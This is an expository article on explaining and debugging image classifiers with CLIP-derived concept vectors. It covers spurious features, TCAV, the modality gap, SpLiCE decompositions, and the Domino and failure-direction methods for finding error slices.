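# Using CLIP as a concept vocabulary to explain and debug vision models

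## Vision classifiers, concepts and right answers for wrong reasons

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "truck" or "bird". Most are neural networks, which learn the task from labeled examples without producing a readable account of how they do it. Concept-based explanation methods describe what such a network has learned in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and see in an image, such as "wheels" or "metallic". Since 2022, researchers have increasingly taken the concepts from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in one shared space. They mainly use the method for debugging, to check whether a classifier relies on the object or on something that happens to accompany it.

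In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to give right answers for the wrong reason. They picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the frame, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with it. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had led to the prediction, only 3 still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

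Test accuracy, the share of correct predictions on pictures held back from training, cannot reveal this fault when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. If every test wolf also stands in snow, a snow detector and a wolf detector get the same perfect score. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the problem in a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It reached 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, because it relied on words from message headers. A second version, trained after the researchers had deleted many of the misleading words, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

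Snow here is a spurious feature, meaning that it occurs with a class in the data but does not define it. Such features also appear in datasets where nobody planted them. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs on which many vision models are trained. They added random noise to either the object or the background and compared how much each hurt the models' performance. For ships and birds, noise in the background often hurt more than noise on the object. The pictures where this happened suggested that the models relied on water and coasts to recognize ships, and on twigs and branches to recognize birds. All the models were more than 90% accurate on clean pictures, but they differed widely in how much they depended on the background. *Token-Based Detection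 of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) adds the example of ImageNet's sports classes, whose pictures often contain people.

### Encoder, embedding and head

A classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the embedding. The head turns the embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

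In a toy example, a photograph has four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The top two measure 0.2 and 0.4, and the bottom two both measure 0.9, as snow might. If the encoder averages each row, the embedding is (0.3, 0.9). A second photograph with the same top and a dark bottom might have the embedding (0.3, 0.1).

A linear head holds one row of weights for each class, with one weight per number in the embedding, plus an offset. The class score is the sum of each number times its weight, plus the offset:

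| Class | Weights | Offset | Score with snow, (0.3, 0.9) | Score without snow, (0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | (−1, 2) | 0 | −0.3 + 1.8 + 0 = 1.5 | −0.3 + 0.2 + 0 = −0.1 |
| Husky | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.3 − 0.9 + 1 = 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.2 |

The prediction is "wolf" for the first photograph and "husky" for the second, regardless of which animal each one shows. The error comes from the weight of 2 that the wolf row gives to the bottom of the frame. Anyone can find it by reading the table, because there are only two numbers and their meanings are known. Real classifiers are harder to inspect. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) studied ResNet18, a fairly small and common image network, in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*. Its embedding has 512 unlabeled numbers, and the head that turns them into ten class scores has 5,130 weights and offsets.

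To compare embeddings, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In the toy example, the direction (0, 1) stands for brightness at the bottom, so it can serve as a concept vector for "snow". The snowy photograph's concept score for snow is 0.9 / √(0.09 + 0.81), about 0.95, and the dark one's is 0.1 / √(0.09 + 0.01), about 0.32. Doubling every number in an embedding would leave its score unchanged, because length cancels out.

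### Where a model looks and what it uses there

An older and still common way to inspect a classifier is the saliency map, an overlay that marks the pixels that mattered most for a prediction. Many saliency maps come from the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. In a related technique, Ribeiro and colleagues grayed out patches of the picture in many random combinations, recorded how the prediction changed, and fitted a linear model that gives each patch a weight.

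Showing where the model looked was enough for the huskies because snow fills patches of its own and a viewer recognizes it at once. Often the location leaves the feature unclear. If a map highlights a truck's wheel, the network could be using roundness, black rubber or the metal of the hub. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves noted that patches cannot explain a model that classifies sepia-toned pictures as "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a map for the class "bear" highlights the head and feet but does not reveal the role of fur, which a concept-based test finds highly significant. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) write in *Explaining Explainability* that even a faithful saliency map shows where the model focused, not what it focused on.

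In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written into each picture, and varied how often the word matched the class. Testing the networks on pictures without words showed whether each one relied on the image or the word. They then showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how much the image and the word had each mattered to the network. The maps conveyed the right order only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and people were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. A systematic review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), is less negative. It finds that saliency maps do not generally help people but can help when the cause of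 an error lies in a particular place in the image, and it describes combining them with concept-based methods as promising for other errors.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues proposed a method that tests for the property directly, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). It starts with a set of pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. The network processes both sets up to a chosen layer, which gives one vector per picture. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups by finding a flat boundary between them. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

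The next step measures whether the class score rises when the network's internal vector z moves a little way along v:

S = lim (h(z + εv) − h(z)) / ε = ∇h(z) · v, as ε goes to 0

Here h is the part of the network that computes the class score from z, and ∇h is its gradient. In the toy classifier, a step of 0.1 along "snow" moves the embedding from (0.3, 0.9) to (0.3, 1.0). The wolf score rises from 1.5 to 1.7, a sensitivity of 2, and the husky score falls from 0.4 to 0.3, a sensitivity of −1. The TCAV score for a class is the share of its pictures with a positive sensitivity, so if the sensitivity to stripes is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. With a linear head, the sensitivity is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score at the final embedding can only be 0 or 1. Intermediate values arise in earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear and the sensitivity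 can differ between pictures.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, yield some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. On two widely used networks, the concepts that passed included red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but also "female" for aprons. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested. In the caption experiment, the TCAV scores closely matched what the networks had actually relied on.

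However, the method requires someone to think of the concept first. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models that verifiably depended on planted artifacts. Concept activation, like the other types of explanation they tried, was ineffective when the user did not know which artifact to look for, especially if it was inconspicuous, such as a blurred background. A longer list of concepts would be more likely to include the right one.

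### The assumption that concepts are directions

TCAV and nearly every method that reads concepts from embeddings assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to one direction in the space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect clear exceptions to the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. They argue that a claim that a feature is linear is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the definition of the feature.

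Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) ran the most extensive test for vision, on 46 encoders, in *Do vision models know that three is three?*. They paired similar pictures that differ in one concept, such as a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3, took the difference between the two embeddings, and checked whether these differences pointed the same way more than those from random pairs did. Within one kind of picture, they did in 99.1% of tests. When a direction learned from one kind of picture, such as digits, was applied to another, such as raised fingers, it beat the random baseline in only 52.2% of tests. This figure depends heavily on the concept, and was 99.3% for the change from dog to horse but 18.3% for dry to wet.

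Transfer between kinds of picture also depends on the model. For the step from two to three, a conventionally trained network failed on 8 of 12 such transfers, while a CLIP model failed on none. This supports using CLIP as a source of concept vectors, although its similarities across kinds of picture were small (0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within one kind).

Even where a direction for a concept exists, the separator may find a different one. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted concept vectors for 148 objects in ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18. For each object, they collected pictures without it that the separator had wrongly accepted, and trained a second separator to accept those pictures. None of its positive examples contained the object, yet it detected the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary separator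 and 50% for guessing. The two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Images generated to match the ordinary vectors showed water around the boats and roads under the cars. A concept vector can thus rely on the background, as the husky classifier did, and its accuracy hides this in the same way. Nicolson and colleagues describe how a vector for "striped" may also encode "red" if the example pictures contain red, and may encode stripes on the right of the frame in particular.

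### RIVAL10 and the price of labels

If a concept vector for boats also encodes water, the remedy is more careful data, such as pictures of boats on trailers and of water without boats. This adds to the work of using TCAV, which already needs labeled pictures for every concept. Mangal and colleagues cite this labeling work, along with doubts about whether the concept directions exist at all, as their reason for using CLIP. Its text encoder can produce a concept vector from a phrase.

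The dataset on which they and several later groups test such methods gives an idea of the labor. Moayeri and colleagues built it and called it RIVAL10. It has 26,484 ImageNet pictures, about 21,200 for training and 5,300 for testing, in ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Every picture carries a yes or no for each of 18 attributes:

- beak, colored eyes, ears, floppy ears, hairy, horns, long snout, mane, tail, wings
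- long, metallic, patterned, rectangular, tall, text, wet, wheels

One outline marks the whole object, and a separate outline marks each attribute present. For attributes of the whole object, such as "metallic", the two outlines are the same. The average picture has a little over four attributes. The attributes carry most of the information needed to tell the classes apart, since a linear classifier given only the 18 attribute labels picks the right class 93.3% of the time.

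The researchers recruited labelers by giving 218 online workers a qualifying exam. Ninety passed, and 39 of those did the main work, at $1.50 for 20 pictures. At that rate, labeling the whole collection once costs a modest sum, roughly $2,000, not counting the outlines. The labels cover only 18 attributes chosen in advance, though, and adding another would mean going through the pictures again.

The labels are also imperfect. On control pictures with known answers, the workers' attribute marks had an average precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.84, so about a fifth of the marks were wrong and about a sixth of the attributes present went unmarked. The later round of outlining could remove false marks but not add missing ones. The test pictures also overlap with the ImageNet data used to train most of the encoders, so high accuracy on RIVAL10 is weak evidence of how well a classifier would do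 on new photographs.

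## How CLIP turns words into concept vectors

CLIP can produce a concept vector from a phrase because it learned from pictures and their captions together. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet, so nobody had to label the pictures. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each.

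At first they trained a model to predict each caption word by word, which proved slow. Matching whole captions to pictures was roughly 12 times as efficient. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, where N is 32,768. The image encoder turns the pictures into embeddings x₁ to x_N, the text encoder turns the captions into embeddings y₁ to y_N, and both sets are scaled to length 1. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is for picture i

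L_i = −log [ exp(x_i · y_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j / τ) ]

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption among all the captions in the batch. A second loss does the same with pictures and captions swapped, and training minimizes the average of the two. The temperature τ is learned and ended at 1/100, so the formula multiplies every cosine similarity by 100, which turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. For example, if a batch held only two captions, with similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 to a picture, the first would get a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%.

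To pick the right caption for a picture out of 32,768, CLIP's encoders have to represent much of what captions mention, including parts, materials and surroundings. A text's embedding works like a row of weights in a linear head and gives each picture a score for how well the text fits it. CLIP's text encoder computes this vector from the words, without the example pictures that TCAV needs.

Radford and colleagues tested this with zero-shot classification, which assigns an image to the class whose caption embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as the original ResNet50, without using any of the 1.28 million labeled training pictures. Across 20 datasets, its average accuracy matched that of a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings with four labeled pictures per class. They attribute this to the fact that language can specify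 a concept directly, whereas a few pictures of boats may leave it unclear whether the label refers to the boat or the water. However, classifiers trained on all the labeled pictures beat the text-based ones by 10 to 25 percentage points on most datasets. The text encoder's direction for a class is therefore often not the best one available in CLIP's embedding space.

### From a phrase to a concept score

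A single word makes a poor input because few training captions are one word long and because words can be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for crane the machine and crane the bird, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a dog. Radford and colleagues therefore put each class name into the template "A photo of a {label}.", which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. Averaging the embeddings from 80 templates raised it by another 3.5 points.

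The same recipe works for concepts. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use about 70 templates, among them "a blurry photo of a {}", "a sketch of the {}" and "a photo of a {} object", which suits adjectives such as "metallic". With m captions t₁ to t_m for a concept and a text encoder g, the concept vector is

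c = a / ‖a‖, where a = (g(t₁) + … + g(t_m)) / m

Averaging the caption embeddings keeps what the captions share and partly cancels out what varies between them, such as blur or the style of a sketch. The concept score of an image is cos(x, c), the cosine similarity between its embedding x and the concept vector c.

Concept scoring works like zero-shot classification, except that it uses concepts instead of class names and skips the last step, which turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. That step makes sense when exactly one class is right. A truck is metallic and has wheels, so a higher score for one concept should not lower the other. Canizales and colleagues keep the separate cosine similarities, which can be negative, and treat the whole list as a description of the image. Adding an attribute to RIVAL10's list would take only a few dozen passes through the text encoder.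 CLIP's mistakes, for example in counting objects, carry over to the scores.

### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that CLIP's image embeddings all lie in one narrow cone and its text embeddings in another, a separation they named the modality gap. A picture and a fitting phrase therefore do not end up close together, although the recipe assumes they do. The researchers embedded 5,000 photographs and captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes. Across pairs, whatever their content, cosine similarity averaged 0.47 between photographs and 0.51 between captions. Both averages would be near zero if the embeddings were spread evenly in all directions. The centers of the image and text embeddings were 0.82 apart, in a space where every embedding has length 1.

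Part of the gap exists before training starts. An encoder with random weights maps its outputs into a narrow cone, and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. Training keeps the cones apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted a trained CLIP's image and text embeddings toward each other, the loss went up. They also trained two small versions from scratch. The one that started with a gap of 0.04 ended at 0.75, and the one that started at 1.19 ended at 1.30. Further training at a higher temperature narrowed or closed the gap.

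Researchers still disagree about how much each cause contributes. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training in a simulation without the differences in initialization and data type, and attributes the gap to the contrastive loss itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists further candidates, including insufficient training and biased training data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as common and pronounced in CLIP-like models.

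For concept scores, a little algebra shows the trouble. Let μ_img be the average image embedding and μ_txt the average text embedding, and write an image as x = μ_img + x′ and a concept as c = μ_txt + c′, so that x′ and c′ hold what is particular to each. Since both have length 1, their cosine similarity is

x · c = μ_img · μ_txt + x′ · μ_txt + μ_img · c′ + x′ · c′

For a given image, the first two terms are the same for every concept, so they don't affect the ranking. The third term differs between concepts but doesn't depend on the image, so a concept whose vector points toward the cone of images gets the same boost to its score for every image. Only the last term compares the content of the image with the meaning of the phrase.

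### Subtracting the averages

The usual correction is mean-centering. It subtracts from each embedding the average of its own kind and scales the result back to length 1:

x̃ = (x − μ_img) / ‖x − μ_img‖

c̃ = (c − μ_txt) / ‖c − μ_txt‖

The corrected concept score is x̃ · c̃. For example, in a two-dimensional space, a truck picture might have the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a dog picture (1, 0), which makes the average image (0.9, 0.3). If "wheels" has the vector (0, 1) and "ears" has (0.6, 0.8), the average text is (0.3, 0.9).

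| Picture | "wheels", raw | "ears", raw | "wheels", centered | "ears", centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Dog | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.60 |

"Ears" has a higher raw score than "wheels" for both pictures because it lies on the side of the text cone nearer the images. After centering but before scaling, the truck's vector is (−0.1, 0.3) and the vector for "wheels" is (−0.3, 0.1). Their dot product is 0.06 and each has length √0.1, so the score is 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6. "Wheels" now ranks above "ears" for the truck, while "ears" still ranks higher for the dog.

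A centered score is relative to the average picture, so it depends on which pictures are averaged. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) averaged over MSCOCO and found that the concepts closest to the average image were ones like "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which apply to photographs in general. Canizales and colleagues instead average over the dataset under study. If that dataset contained only trucks, this would subtract much of the "wheels" concept from every picture.

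The evidence that centering helps is mixed. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, leaving it out made their decompositions worse on all three measures, including agreement with human-written captions. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, studied a related correction that moves the two cones toward each other. As the gap shrank, zero-shot accuracy over ten datasets first rose and then fell. The correction adds a different amount to each class's score, and the model began assigning images it had previously classified correctly to the classes that gained most. Mean-centering moves each cone to the origin rather than to a common midpoint, so these results do not carry over exactly. But it also changes the scores of different concepts by different amounts, which helps when the differences it removes are an accident of geometry and does harm when they carry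 information.

Later methods correct more than the average. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) also matches the spread of each dimension, since two sets of embeddings can have the same average but different spreads. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) subtract the average text embedding, then adjust the concept vectors so that they are all at right angles to each other, because a model may give "baldness" and "male" nearly the same direction. They add that either step can be unnecessary or even introduce noise, depending on the vision-language model.

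### SpLiCE: an image as a short sum of concepts

Scoring concepts one at a time gives long lists with many overlapping entries. A dog picture scores high on "dog", "puppy", "pet" and "terrier", and the list does not show how much of the image embedding these concepts account for together. SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, instead represents the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights.

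Such a sum can exist only if a picture contains few concepts, CLIP encodes those concepts and not incidental matters such as lighting, the embeddings of concepts add up, and the image and text encoders agree. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that these conditions hold exactly. To test whether embeddings add up, they placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank one and approximated the composite's embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights were between 0.42 and 0.48, close to a plain average, and the result had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 to the real embedding. For two texts joined together, the similarity was 0.88. Addition is therefore a fair approximation, but it leaves a good deal of the real embedding unexplained.

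Let z be the centered image embedding and C a table whose columns are the centered concept vectors. The ideal solution is the list of weights w with the fewest nonzero entries that still reproduces z closely:

minimize ‖w‖₀ subject to cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε and w ≥ 0

Here ‖w‖₀ counts the nonzero weights. Searching through all combinations of 15,000 concepts is impractical, so SpLiCE solves an easier problem that charges for the sum of the weights instead of their number:

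minimize ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁ subject to w ≥ 0

The first part measures the error, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights. A larger λ leaves fewer concepts with nonzero weights. If all the concept vectors were at right angles to each other, each weight would be the concept score minus λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.25, scores of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.3 for "grass" would become weights of 0.35 and 0.05. Suppose a third concept, "puppy", has a score of 0.55 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 to "dog". The weight on "dog" already accounts for 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315 of the score for "puppy". The remaining 0.235 is less than λ, so "puppy" gets no weight, even though it scores much higher than "grass".

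The weights must be positive because CLIP does not place opposites in opposite directions, so a negative weight on "day" does not mean "night". For 71 pairs of opposites, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.72 before centering and 0.14 after it, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would have a similarity of −1. Allowing negative weights reproduced the embeddings slightly better, but the resulting lists included concepts that were not in the picture.

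With 5 to 20 concepts per image, the decompositions are short enough to read, and they revealed patterns in well-known datasets. In ImageNet, the decompositions of monarch butterfly pictures included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the validation pictures of monarchs did show purple flowers. In CIFAR100, a collection of tiny pictures in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman". At least 70 of the class's 600 pictures showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. In a user study with 20 ImageNet pictures, participants rated SpLiCE's concepts as more relevant to the picture and more informative than those of two earlier methods. These findings describe the pictures as CLIP encodes them, and don't show whether a classifier trained on the pictures uses the flowers.

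To test how much information the weights keep, Bhalla and colleagues turned them back into an embedding and used it for zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 concepts, accuracy stayed at 96% on a dataset of everyday objects and fell from 67% to 66% on a dataset of scenes, but it fell from 92% to 83% on a third. The embeddings themselves were reconstructed much less accurately, and by cosine similarity were often no closer to the originals than reconstructions from 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly meaningless noise, which would explain why accuracy usually drops so little. This is plausible for CLIP's own predictions, but another classifier may rely on part of what is missing. When Canizales and colleagues used SpLiCE on VGG19, an older image network, the reconstruction often changed the prediction before they had removed any concept.

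Nouns also take weight from other words. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that "lemon" is a shorter way to write "yellow" plus "fruit". This is a drawback for debugging, because a classifier may depend on the color alone, and "yellow" can have a weight of zero even when the picture contains yellow. Scoring each concept separately avoids this problem, because the score for "lemon" does not affect the score for "yellow".

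### Choosing the vocabulary

Both kinds of reading can only use the concepts on the list. Some researchers use a list from experts, such as the features dermatologists look for in a melanoma, or from a labeled dataset such as RIVAL10. These lists are short and relevant, but they contain only what people already consider important. Others ask a language model to describe each class. Its description of a wolf will probably include fur and pointed ears, but not snow. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced their vocabulary with one that earlier researchers had generated this way, both accuracy and reconstruction became markedly worse.

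Their own vocabulary came from captions in LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs used to train many versions of CLIP. It holds the 10,000 most frequent single words and the 5,000 most frequent two-word phrases, after filtering. The source seems to matter little, since 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions gave almost the same results on CIFAR100. Size mattered more, as zero-shot accuracy was lower with 5,000 words from either source.

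Canizales and colleagues built on this procedure in 2026:

1. They started with the roughly 13,000 most frequent words in MSCOCO captions.
2. They kept only words that also appear in CoreWordNet, a lexicon of words with well-defined meanings, which removed "the", "in" and the like.
3. They compared the text embeddings of all pairs of words and, wherever the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9, dropped the less frequent word.
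4. They dropped words too similar to the names of the classes, because explaining "truck" by "lorry" would be of no use.

This left 1,500 concepts. Synonyms may remain despite the 0.9 limit, because CLIP's training never compares two texts with each other. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that two phrases can be equally close to the same picture while the distance between them remains unconstrained. Conversely, Bhalla and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.87, just below the limit, between a concept and the same concept with "not" in front of it.

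For each classifier, Canizales and colleagues then kept only the 150 to 300 concepts with the strongest average scores on its pictures, because their search for explanations slows as the list grows. This step could drop a spurious feature that occurs in only a few pictures, since its average score would be low.

The effect of a missing concept depends on the method. With separate scores, leaving out "snow" doesn't change the other scores. A related word such as "winter" may come out on top and hint at the omission, but if the list has no such word, the scores give no sign that anything is missing. In a SpLiCE decomposition, the weight moves to neighboring concepts. The curly-coated retriever, a breed that the vocabulary lacks, appears as "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which is a good description of a black retriever with curly fur. The substitution works less well for the many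 animal species in ImageNet with names like "red-breasted merganser", which one or two common words cannot capture. SpLiCE's accuracy on ImageNet improved significantly when Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the vocabulary. Adding a word is easy, but someone has to notice that it is missing, which was also the difficulty with TCAV in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues.

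## First diagnoses made by passing images through CLIP

Researchers in 2022 started from the classifier's mistakes instead of a list of concepts, which may lack the one that matters. They ran its test images through CLIP, looked for regions of the embedding space where the classifier was often wrong, and then searched for words to describe those regions. A slice is a group of images that share a property, and an error slice is one on which the classifier does much worse than on the rest. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Some rely on the drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often fail on patients without one. Hospital records may not indicate which X-rays show a drain, so researchers can't simply look up the accuracy on the slice without drains.

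### Domino: grouping similar errors

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed, needs three things for each test image: its CLIP embedding z, its true label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that every image comes from one of several groups. Each group has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a typical mix of labels and a typical mix of predictions. The fit maximizes

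ℓ = Σ_i log Σ_j p_j · N_j(z_i) · [P_j(y_i) · P_j(ŷ_i)]^γ

Here p_j is the share of images in group j, N_j(z_i) measures how well image i's embedding fits the group, and P_j(y_i) and P_j(ŷ_i) are the shares of the group with image i's label and with its prediction. With γ = 0, the method groups images by content alone. A larger γ favors groups whose members also share the same kind of error, though the images in them look somewhat less alike. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10.

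Domino fitted 25 groups, many of which can contain mostly correct predictions. To find the groups with many errors, it compares each group's mix of labels with its mix of predictions. Suppose that 10% of the pictures in a group contain a bird, but a bird detector reports one in 70%. The shares differ by 0.6 for "bird" and 0.6 for "no bird", a total of 1.2 out of a possible 2, which would rank the group near the top. If the pictures mostly show empty skies, the detector has probably learned to associate sky with birds.

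Domino names a group by subtracting the average embedding of the group's most common class from the group's own average embedding, then picking the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the difference. The subtraction removes what is typical of the class as a whole. It also keeps the modality gap from affecting the ranking, because both averages come from images and the offset they share cancels. For ImageNet, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

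Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the method on 1,235 classifiers with a known error slice, on which accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower. They produced the slices in three ways:

- They made one kind of object rare, at 1% to 10% of its class.
- They made the label correlate with another attribute, with a strength of 0.2 to 0.8.
- They gave 1% to 30% of the images of one kind a wrong label.

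Of the classifiers, 984 worked on photographs, 221 on chest X-rays and 30 on recordings of brain activity. CLIP represents medical data poorly, so for the X-rays and recordings the researchers trained similar models on the data and the doctors' reports about them. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This figure may understate Domino's usefulness, because a trained classifier can have other faults that Domino finds instead of the planted one. On photographs, Domino's top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlated ones and 39% of the mislabeled ones.

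Two comparisons in the same experiments qualify the case for CLIP. BiT, an encoder trained without text, was as good as CLIP at finding the slices of photographs on which the trained classifiers failed, so language was essential only for naming those slices. For correlated attributes in photographs, sorting the images by true label and prediction, without clustering, worked better than the mixture model. If a bird detector relies on sky, for example, most of its false positives will be pictures of sky, so sorting already groups them together.

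*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested whether such groups help people describe where a model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues showed 15 computer science students groups of pictures of objects such as trains or broccoli, and asked them to describe where an object-detection model failed. They then collected more pictures that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was more than 20 points below its accuracy for that object. With Domino's groups, 73% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 35% for random sets of mistakes.

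However, a description that fitted more of the pictures in a group was no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suspect that methods designed to collect errors pick an unrepresentative sample. For instance, if a model misses 10 of 200 trains in snow, the method may group those 10 together and lead people to conclude that the model has a problem with snow, although it recognizes 95% of such trains. All three people who saw the same group also gave equivalent descriptions only a quarter of the time, counting groups from a second method.

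Domino's groups can also contain many images from outside the error slice. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) retested Domino in *CB-SLICE*, which introduces a competing method. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, and the error slices are the exceptions. For an ordinary classifier, 53% of the ten most typical images in Domino's best-matching groups belonged to the slice in question, but only 5% of all the images in those groups did. On three other datasets, the share for whole groups ranged from 14% to 58%. The top ten images may therefore give a fair idea of the fault, but retraining on the whole group would bring in many unrelated images.

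### Failure directions

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, replaced the groups with a single direction for each class. They took images held back from training and fitted a linear separator in CLIP's embedding space between those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The procedure resembles the fitting of a concept activation vector, with correct and incorrect predictions in place of striped and random pictures. For an image embedding x, the separator computes

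h(x) = w · x + b

A positive value predicts that the classifier will be right, and a negative value predicts that it will be wrong. The vector w is the failure direction, and the images with the lowest values are the ones most strongly predicted to be misclassified. If the mistakes have nothing in common, no flat boundary will predict them on new images, so the separator's accuracy on those images indicates how systematic the mistakes are.

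Captions go through the same separator. Let r be the embedding of a general caption, such as "a photo of a cat", and c that of a more specific one, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass". The difference, scaled to length 1, represents what the second caption adds:

d = (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

The caption with the lowest h(d) describes the failure. The subtraction cancels the offset that all texts share, just as subtracting image averages cancels an offset in Domino.

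In one test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell old faces from young ones using photographs of celebrities. The training data contained four times as many old men as old women and four times as many young women as young men. The classifier was right for more than 90% of the old men and young women, but for only 54% of the old women and 57% of the young men. These last two groups made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images the separators flagged. The top captions for mistakes in the class "old" all described young women. The sex was correct but the age was wrong, since everyone in that class was labeled "old". Domino's phrases for the same classifier included "a photo of tina turner" and "a photo of her debut album", which indicate women less directly.

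A second test used 20 broad classes with five kinds of object each, such as beavers and dolphins among the aquatic mammals. In each class, Jain and colleagues removed three quarters of the training images of one kind. The method then chose among five captions, one for each kind, and picked the depleted kind in 16 of the 20 classes.

On datasets without planted faults, the directions pointed to white cats on grass, red wolves with certain coat colors, and whether a person was holding a tench, a kind of fish. Among chest X-rays of patients without fluid around the lungs, 38% were taken from front to back, a position used for patients too ill to stand. These front-to-back X-rays made up 55% of the classifier's mistakes and 60% of the images the separator flagged. The classifier may therefore treat the position as a sign of illness.

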